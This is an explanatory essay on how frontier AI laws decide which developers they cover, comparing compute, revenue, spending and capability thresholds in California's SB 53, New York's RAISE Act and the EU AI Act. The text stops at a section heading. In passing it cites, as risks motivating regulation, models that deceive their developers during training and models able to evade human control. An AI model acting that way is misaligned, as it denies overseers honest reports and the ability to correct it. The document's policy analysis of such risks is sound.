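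Banking also offers a model of continuous supervision, which is much more intrusive than requiring companies to publish documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan left open how far to go, from disclosure alone to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, partly because they suspected they might disagree. Their later work did differ. Ball's 2025 draft relied on existing common law to compensate people for harm and added only duties of disclosure. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that liability was inadequate and in some respects perverse, and called for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks in advance.

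By June 2026 Ball was also proposing more than disclosure. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system for individual models, with requirements that nobody knew. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposed instead to regulate the labs and have government-certified auditors check each one against its own published safety framework. One reader, replying on Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, praised him for abandoning the model as the unit of regulation but objected that auditing a lab against rules it wrote itself is circular. A company-based trigger doesn't solve that problem, because it determines only which companies get audited.

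### Regulators' limited attention

Few government officials understand frontier AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted those who do to concentrate on the companies where the risks are greatest. A high spending threshold would keep the number of covered companies small. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later used the same reasoning to limit its blueprint for federal regulation to a handful of well-resourced developers.

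A compute threshold covers more models as computing becomes cheaper. According to JD Supra, one analysis projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The number of companies would grow more slowly if each released many of these models. For example, ten companies with twenty models each would account for 200 models.

The strength of the argument from limited attention depends on how much work the state has to do. Under a disclosure law, the companies write the documents, and an additional company may add little more than some reading and an occasional incident report to the government's work. If officials have to inspect companies or judge their safety measures, each additional company takes staff away from the others. The argument is therefore much stronger for the bank-style supervision used as a comparison than for the transparency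 laws California and New York enacted.

### Whether company thresholds need fewer updates

Ball and Ramakrishnan also predicted that lawmakers would have to update a company-based trigger much less often than a model-based one. They expected the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models, and thought legislators without technical training could follow those changes more easily.

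The record so far seems to contradict the prediction that the compute threshold would age badly. It stayed at 10^26 from SB 1047 in 2024 through SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, while revenue thresholds rose. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and this had risen to $500 million by the time the legislature passed the bill. Anthropic raised its own suggested revenue threshold by the same amount between July 2025 and June 2026.

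A revenue threshold becomes outdated when growth and inflation bring in companies that lawmakers never meant to cover. But California raised its threshold fivefold within one legislative session, too short a time for growth and inflation to explain the increase. The increase was part of a political bargain over how much the bill should do. The later California State Assembly analysis lists it among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and of a rulemaking power for the attorney general.

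The other increases are not independent evidence that thresholds become outdated either, because the same $500 million figure probably spread from one bargain. Anthropic's new figure, which it did not explain, matches California's. ArcaMax reports that a 2026 federal draft would also apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely follows the state laws.

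The episode reveals a weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan did not discuss. Companies can easily tell which side of a dollar threshold they will fall on, so they know what to lobby for. Spending thresholds may have the same weakness. Anthropic kept its threshold at $1 billion a year, but Ball reduced his to a third of that within months of the Carnegie paper, without suggesting that the industry had changed.

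Their prediction is still plausible for a law meant to cover only the leading companies, although no one has yet tested it over a long enough period. A spending threshold can become outdated in two ways. As budgets grow, more companies cross it. A developer that spends $150 million a year and doubles its budget annually will spend $1.2 billion three years later. The cost of training a model with a given dangerous capability may also fall, so that smaller companies can build one while spending well below the threshold. This change is harder to see in company accounts than budget growth.

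In its 2025 comments on the draft of California's expert report, LawAI expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete and put more weight on making updates quick and easy. For now, it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Orrick notes that California's yearly review of SB 53 covers both kinds of threshold.

### If dangerous capability spreads

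Ball and Ramakrishnan raised two objections to their own proposal. The first was that companies might divide up their spending to stay below the threshold. They were fairly confident that the law could handle this, since courts already have ways of treating related companies as one. They were more concerned about the second, that dangerous capabilities might spread. In a few years, models well behind the frontier might be able to help many people make biological weapons, and a law that covered only the largest developers would miss most of the companies and individuals who had such models.

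They replied that company-based rules would still be necessary in that world, though no longer sufficient. The most advanced developers would still create distinctive risks, such as models that deceive their developers during training, and the greater capabilities of their models could make familiar risks worse. Someone would also have to investigate what the newest systems could do.

That is a convincing reason to regulate the largest developers, but not to exempt the others, and the paper acknowledges that it has no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. If a manageable number of smaller firms were responsible for a particular danger, a second company-based regime might cover them. Once the models had spread further, governments might consider strict controls on possessing and using them, but the paper warns that such controls could threaten personal liberty and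 probably wouldn't work without close international cooperation. It more readily recommends investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

### Hybrid designs

Ball and Ramakrishnan were open to a trigger based partly on models. A law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and then regulate all of that developer's risky activities. The law would therefore cover the company's algorithms, staff vetting and smaller models. The authors thought this would bring many of the benefits they wanted and could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the faults of counting compute.

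They also mentioned a law covering only companies that have a model above 10^26 operations and spend above a certain amount. That would exempt a startup like the hypothetical Birch, but also a rich developer with many small models. The second exemption fits badly with their warning about systems of many models.

SB 53 is closer to the first design because, as Lawfare points out, its basic duties apply even before a developer earns any revenue. For the heavier duties, it uses a revenue threshold, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would have used spending.

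Michigan's House Bill 4668 measures both the company and the model in dollars and has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It applies to entities that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and also put $5 million or more into one model. The $100 million threshold is a tenth of the Carnegie figure, and the $5 million threshold is low enough that the company's total spending would decide most cases. The bill would thus put the kind of measure favored in the Carnegie proposal into law, but it would cover far more companies than that proposal intended.

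*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading developers, suggests a way to cover dangerous systems that are not at the general frontier. A law could set one threshold for general capability and others for specific areas of risk, and meeting any one of them would be enough for a developer to be covered. The law could then apply to a small company with a powerful biological model, whatever its budget. But this would require a usable test of danger in each area, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had hoped to avoid by measuring the company.

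## The case for measuring training compute, and its limits

Both hybrid triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered still included training compute, and the laws of California and New York also use it. Legislators keep choosing this measure because it gives some indication of how capable a model is, and because a developer knows the figure before training begins. But even its defenders consider it a crude guide to danger, and it has become cruder since 2024 because developers have changed how they build models.

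### What compute measures well

The fullest defences of compute thresholds are *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues. Both rely mainly on scaling laws. Across many training runs, researchers have found that a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting data) falls at a predictable rate as training compute grows. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

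Toner and Fist add that the correlation is strong within a given type of model. Compute is a fairly good way to rank two language models, but a poor way to compare a language model with a model of proteins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which introduced the first compute thresholds, therefore set one at 10^26 operations for models in general and another at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues warn that it may be hard to verify how much biological data went into a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

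Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might be able to lower its model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable. But if it cuts training compute and keeps its methods the same, it gets a weaker and probably safer model.

Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a law can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft.

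In principle, outsiders can check compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. But SB 53 does not require cloud companies to report anything, and a developer with its own data centres has no outside provider, so the public has to rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, often has to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. An error of average size in either direction would put the true figure at 2.9 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26, so it is unclear from this estimate whether GPT-4.5 is a frontier model under California's law.

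A compute threshold has the advantage of exempting most startups and universities without a separate test of their size, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. The second figure is below the $100 million that SB 1047 used, partly because they assumed a low rental price. Both estimates cover only the final run and exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

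That protection weakens over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If this continues, a training run of 10^26 operations will cost the same by about 2031 as a run of 10^25 did in 2024.

### A worked estimate

Developers commonly estimate the compute of a language model with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters to improve it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this rule to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active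 parameters count.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives about 15 trillion tokens as typical of leading models. The estimate is then:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens. A model with two-thirds more parameters and two-thirds more data would also just exceed it.

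A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, uses the version of this method in the EU's guidelines. In one stage of training, 128 chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second each ran for just under four days at 85 percent of that speed. That comes to 8.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the European threshold. Most small developers could do this arithmetic quickly and find that they are far below either threshold.

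### The verdict of California's working group

Newsom's expert working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. The report compared four kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable |
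| Cost-level | Training compute | US plants need permits above a given tonnage of air pollution | Not to be used alone |
| Model-level | Results on tests of hacking ability | US limit on lead in children's products | Promising, but hard to apply |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but hard to apply |

The group called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape." Its milder warning, that thresholds "should not be used alone," applied only to cost-level thresholds such as compute.

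The group gave two reasons for its warning against customary measures of company size that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. First, small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had relatively few employees. Second, a test of company size could cover huge firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The warning might not apply to a test of spending on frontier AI research, but gross revenue is the kind of measure the group meant.

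The group's advice still allows for an exemption like California's. It told lawmakers to start with the purpose of the law, and said that a threshold based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if they want to encourage startups. SB 53's compute test excludes large firms like the hypothetical retailer Cedar, but its revenue test still exempts a company like Birch from the heavier duties.

The group acknowledged that training compute is measurable and known early, but said it predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. It thought compute might work best as a first screen that is easy to apply. Commenters on the draft disagreed about whether to keep compute thresholds or dismiss them more firmly, though all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws.

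The group also warned against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, that discretion had led to widespread "null compliance". A compute figure that only the developer can see creates the same risk. Revenue is less exposed to this risk because auditors and tax authorities already examine it.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came in 2024 from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

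Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but wanted to use it only as an initial filter to pick out models worth examining. Tests would then determine which safeguards each model needed. A cruder measure should trigger lighter and more provisional duties.

Their reply suits SB 53's fairly light duties. But the law lacks the next step they describe, because it assigns the heavier duties by revenue rather than by tests of the model. Nobody examines a model that falls below the compute threshold, so models that the threshold wrongly excludes are not caught later. Most of the newer criticisms are about these models.

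### Computing at the time of use

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better the longer they work. These steps use more computation at inference, when someone runs the model, and none of it counts as training compute.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that training compute thresholds could fail entirely, because a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it by using more compute to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Such a model would be below even the European threshold.

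Epoch AI could not estimate o1's training compute, but thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Unless the additional training used a very large amount of compute, o1 would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one, even though it was far better than GPT-4o at difficult mathematics.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a model at GPT-4's level is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, because the gains level off until researchers find ways to extend them. Inference also costs money each time the model is used, whereas a developer pays for training once. Offering a small model with heavy inference to millions of people is therefore expensive, but a single attacker with a large budget might be able to afford that much inference for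 their own use.

Simply counting inference compute toward the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on the user. The same model could be exempt when one customer asks a short question and covered when another runs it for a week, so the developer could not know before release whether it would be covered. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 for the main training run and adding a lower threshold to cover some smaller systems.

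Caputo sees a more basic problem with compute thresholds, which assume that developers make progress mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If other methods become just as important, many more companies may be able to build leading models, and regulators will no longer know whom to watch. He recommends more transparency and closer attention to data, inference and new algorithms. His argument supports light duties for more developers and weighs against a high revenue threshold.

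### What belongs in the count

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives scores for them and is adjusted accordingly. Developers can count this computation in several ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts generating the answers, running a reference model to evaluate them, and adjusting the model. For each token generated, the first two steps each take about two operations per parameter and the adjustment takes about six. The total is therefore about ten operations per parameter, while a developer that counted only the adjustment would report about six.

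Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model with 400 billion parameters, which then generates 5 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. The narrow count adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.7 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. The full count adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, just above it.

Other items are open to dispute. *Thomson* includes 32 chips that ran separate models as judges to score the answers. A recital in the EU's law, an explanatory passage before the main text, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model) in the total. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention judges or synthetic data. The same company could therefore report different totals in the EU and California, even without deliberately undercounting.

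Heim and Koessler would avoid most of these disputes by counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that measuring every later version of a model would be impractical, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. They recognized that later improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but wanted regulators to account for this when setting the threshold and testing the model. Their 1 percent figure predates reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning, so excluding that compute would now distort the total more.

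The method of counting compute hardly matters for the leading companies, because their largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company makes up the 8 percent difference in the example in about three weeks. A smaller developer may stay near the threshold for much longer and is less likely to have staff who can work out whether it is over.

### Better methods and a fixed line

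Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover a model trained with that smaller amount. Distillation can reduce the amount further for a company that has access to a stronger model.

Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but Heim and Koessler show why they may also have reason to raise it. As computing gets cheaper, companies with fewer resources will cross any fixed threshold. Experience may also show that models just above it are fairly harmless, and society may learn to defend itself better. A lower threshold would therefore cover more of the dangerous models, but also more of the small developers that legislators want to spare.

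Adding a revenue or spending test, as Anthropic's 2026 framework does, can ease this conflict, but it also exempts a small developer whose efficient new model is dangerous.

### How the 10^26 threshold has aged

Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. No known model had reached it at the time. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations and rates the estimate as high-precision.

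Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after Newsom signed SB 53, states that no current model meets the law's compute threshold because the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Both claims are wrong. Grok-3 had passed the threshold seven months before the signing, and even GPT-4 was less than one order of magnitude below it. The article also says the law covers five to eight companies, but it would cover none if nobody had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

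In May 2025 Epoch AI also projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in later years. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing and the length of runs. It then assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the same distribution as it had since 2010, and adjusted for how many developers would stay close to the frontier. The results depend heavily on how much companies invest.

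| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures include only publicly known models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they are widely used or highly cited. They also count a model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry because the company built R1 from V3. A law that required a report for every substantially changed version would produce many more reports than the number of models counted in the table.

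The lower European threshold will cover more models sooner. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

This growth is a fault if "frontier" means the models that extend the limits of AI, which are the ones Toner and Fist preferred to regulate. A threshold with 200 models above it would be far too low for that purpose. If the law is instead meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the number should grow as more companies reach that level. Because methods improve, a typical model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than Grok-3 was, so it would be odd to exempt it merely because such models had become common.

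### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act uses its compute threshold more flexibly than California does. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are mainly models with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act has no revenue test, so even a startup like the hypothetical Birch would have these duties.

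Developers may rebut the presumption, but they must show that their model is less capable than the most advanced models, Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes crossing the threshold as sufficient for coverage but not necessary. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers its size, training data, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

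The Commission may itself raise or lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass.

Caputo doubts that the flexible parts of the European system will matter as much as its compute threshold. Officials cannot examine every general-purpose model, so they need a simple cutoff to decide where to look. He also thinks "used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover the computation that makes reasoning models capable. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but only after someone noticed it.

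### Defining the frontier by capability

Maldonado wants to replace fixed compute figures in American law. She sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure, and objects that two models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules because one took more computation to train. She argues that Congress should direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly, in consultation with companies.

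Biden's executive order included an early definition based on what a model can do, alongside its compute figures. It covered models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This definition is closer to what lawmakers fear than any count of operations, but a startup could not easily tell whether its own model met it.

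Precise test scores would be clearer, but Heim and Koessler warn that benchmarks can quickly go out of date. The working group also asked which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to have legal consequences. Test scores pose a further problem for a transparency law, which is partly meant to make developers disclose how they test their models. If coverage depended only on the results of those tests, the state would need the information before it could legally require developers to provide it.

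Maldonado also wants the category to remain small, which may conflict with her focus on dangerous capabilities. A model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so after more advanced models are released, but a definition that covers only the most advanced models would eventually exclude it.

Compute and capability tests work better in sequence. A law could require every developer above a compute threshold to test its model and report the results, which would then determine whether heavier duties apply. Alternatively, it could follow the EU and let a developer above the threshold avoid those duties by proving that its model is less capable. Either approach would spare small companies more precisely than a revenue test, since Birch would escape the heavier duties only if its model were weak. But proving this to a regulator takes tests, staff and probably lawyers, and for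 a company of Birch's size that could cost more than writing the documents SB 53 requires.

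## Requiring both: how California and New York came to combine compute and revenue

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act started with a revenue test. In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed that December used computation and the cost of that computation to decide who was covered. California added a test of the developer's revenue and settled its final form in about two months of bargaining, and New York later copied that test so that the two laws would match.

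### Three versions of SB 53

The 8 July version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July. Revenue did not affect who was covered or what they had to do, so Birch, the hypothetical startup with $40 million in revenue, would have had the same duties as Google.

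Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said this test already limited the bill to well-resourced companies. In his statement for the hearing, he noted that companies training such models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. He still agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million.

The committee's staff wanted the new condition partly to avoid unduly burdening smaller startups. In the passage proposing it, they did not estimate those burdens or name a startup that had trained a model that large. They took the figure from a blog post Anthropic had published nine days earlier, in which the company gave it only as an example.

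Staff also presented the revenue condition as a response to the expert working group's doubts about compute, although the group had been even more critical of generic tests of company size. If compute predicts risk poorly, some dangerous models may fall below the compute threshold, and requiring developers to meet a revenue threshold as well cannot bring those models under the rules. The case for the amendment therefore depends on the cost to startups.

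The amended bill of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and divided the duties into two tiers. Three of the earlier hypothetical companies, each with a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, show the effects.

| Version of SB 53 | Birch, $40 million revenue | Hazel, $300 million revenue | Alder, $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July: compute only | All duties | All duties | All duties |
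| 16 July: compute, and revenue above $100 million | No duties | All duties | All duties |
| 5 September: compute, with heavier duties above $500 million | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 11 September, lists the lighter duties for companies below $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill. Those lighter duties narrowed the bill for Hazel but widened it for Birch, which the July amendment would have exempted entirely. The enacted law spares more companies the heavier duties than the July amendment would have, but it gives every frontier developer some duties.

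The September version also covered fewer models. In July, a developer with one model above 10^26 operations had duties for its other foundation models too, and had to explain in its safety protocol how it excluded any of them as harmless. This was close to the hybrid approach, in which one large model makes the whole company subject to the rules, that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a sensible intermediate step. By September the duties applied only to models above the threshold, so a developer's framework no longer had to mention a smaller model, even one that specialised in biology.

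### What else the opponents obtained

Staff listed about a dozen concessions to the bill's opponents, including the higher revenue figure and the removal of the audits planned for 2030. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from using models internally, companies would send the state confidential summaries. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm. At least one change made the bill stricter, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

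These concessions make the higher revenue figure harder to justify as relief for startups. The July amendment would have exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from a bill with yearly audits and large fines. By September the bill had lost most of its expensive duties, so a company with $300 million in revenue needed an exemption less than it would have in July, yet that was when the legislature exempted it from the heavier tier. The two changes make more sense as a bargain with the bill's opponents, who would want both fewer duties and fewer companies subject to them.

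The concessions had not visibly won over the opponents by the September hearing. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared in print only late the week before. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 to 8.

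### Duties above and below $500 million

The final text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, separates the tiers as follows. The table also includes the protections for employees.

| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Seven basic facts | The same facts, plus summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
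| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also none about compliance with its framework |
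| Safety staff | No retaliation for protected disclosures | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The seven facts are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most developers would publish these facts anyway when they release a product. The list doesn't include whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, or what the tests found.

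Incident reports could reveal more, but the law exempts them from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The rule against misleading statements applies to developers in both tiers, though a small developer can comply by saying nothing about catastrophic risk.

The difference between the tiers is greatest for a company that releases no models. The basic report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A lab with no revenue could therefore train a model above 10^26 operations, use it internally for a year and publish nothing. It would still have to report a critical safety incident and could not retaliate against safety staff. A large frontier developer doing the same would have to publish a framework covering internal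 use and regularly send the state summaries of the risks it had assessed.

New York has the same two tiers and adds a few duties to the upper one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

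The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, a list California does not require. It should show which developers consider themselves above $500 million in revenue. It won't show which smaller companies have trained a frontier model, so it will be little help in counting the developers that the revenue test exempts from the heavier duties.

Large frontier developers also share the office's running costs, so each company that the revenue test leaves out of the upper tier slightly raises the others' share. If the office cost $5 million a year and the companies split it equally, ten companies would pay $500,000 each, and five would pay $1 million each.

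### Who can change the definitions

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in place. The committee's staff expected models to need less compute over time to become dangerous, and noted that compute might stop being the best measure. The Attorney General could have replaced the compute threshold with a capability test or a financial one.

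Any definition adopted under that power had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature and propose how to deal with them. But the Attorney General could not add them to the definition without a new law.

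The September version gave the review to the Department of Technology and reduced it to yearly advice, which the legislature can ignore. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

The Attorney General's power never extended to small companies with dangerous models, so its loss changed little for them. The loss of the special report may matter more. The enacted text requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier developer focused on companies "themselves at the frontier" and the definition of a large frontier developer focused on those with ample resources. It does not separately require the department to warn the legislature about companies outside both groups, even though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that they may become dangerous.

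The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a spending test, the department would favour one in its review too.

New York, by contrast, lets its new office write rules to carry out the act and consider additional requirements for reporting or publication. The clause granting this power does not mention changing the definitions, so the office can add to what companies disclose but probably cannot change which companies are covered. From January 2028 it must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend updates to the law.

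The clause does not restrict the additional requirements to large frontier developers, so the office might be able to ask a company like Birch for a summary of its risk tests. That would narrow the gap between the tiers without changing the revenue threshold. But the office would have trouble enforcing the request, because the act's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

### What New York's original act measured

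Law firms describe New York's first test differently. Cooley says the original act covered companies that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), written three days after Hochul signed the act, gives only the $100 million total.

Both descriptions match some version of the bill, but DLA Piper's matches the one that became law. The New York State Senate's introduced text and first amended version both included the $5 million condition in the definition of a large developer. The second amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), numbered S. 6953-B, removed it from that definition. The 2026 amendment identifies the act it replaces by that number, which shows that S. 6953-B was the version enacted.

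The text that Hochul signed defined a large developer by two conditions:

- it had trained at least one frontier model;
- it had spent more than $100 million in total on the computing costs of training frontier models.

The second condition had no time limit, so it was not a test of $100 million a year.

Under the original act, a frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The act also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, and the $5 million figure now applied only to those. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million, so the second condition on the developer could exclude only companies whose frontier models were all distilled. For everyone else, the only money test was the cost of a single training run.

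Like SB 1047, the act measured that cost by the market price of cloud computing, regardless of what the developer paid, so a company with its own chips would have had to work out what renting them would have cost. The act counted only the final training run, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries. A lab could therefore have spent $2 billion on research without becoming a large developer if the final run of its best model cost $90 million.

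The cost test also had the same weakness as SB 1047, because as computing gets cheaper, a model can use more of it before reaching the threshold. Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a model already needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million.

Cooley's description also overstates what the 2026 amendment removed. The firm lists an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers among the deletions, but S. 6953-B contains neither. DLA Piper notes that an earlier version included the whistleblower protections but the final bill did not. California's Assembly privacy committee made a similar mistake in July 2025, when its staff pointed to the RAISE Act's audits as a sign of how important auditing could be. Their analysis cites the first amended version of the New York bill. The committee then added audits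 to SB 53, partly following a provision that New York had already dropped from its bill.

### New York adopts California's definitions

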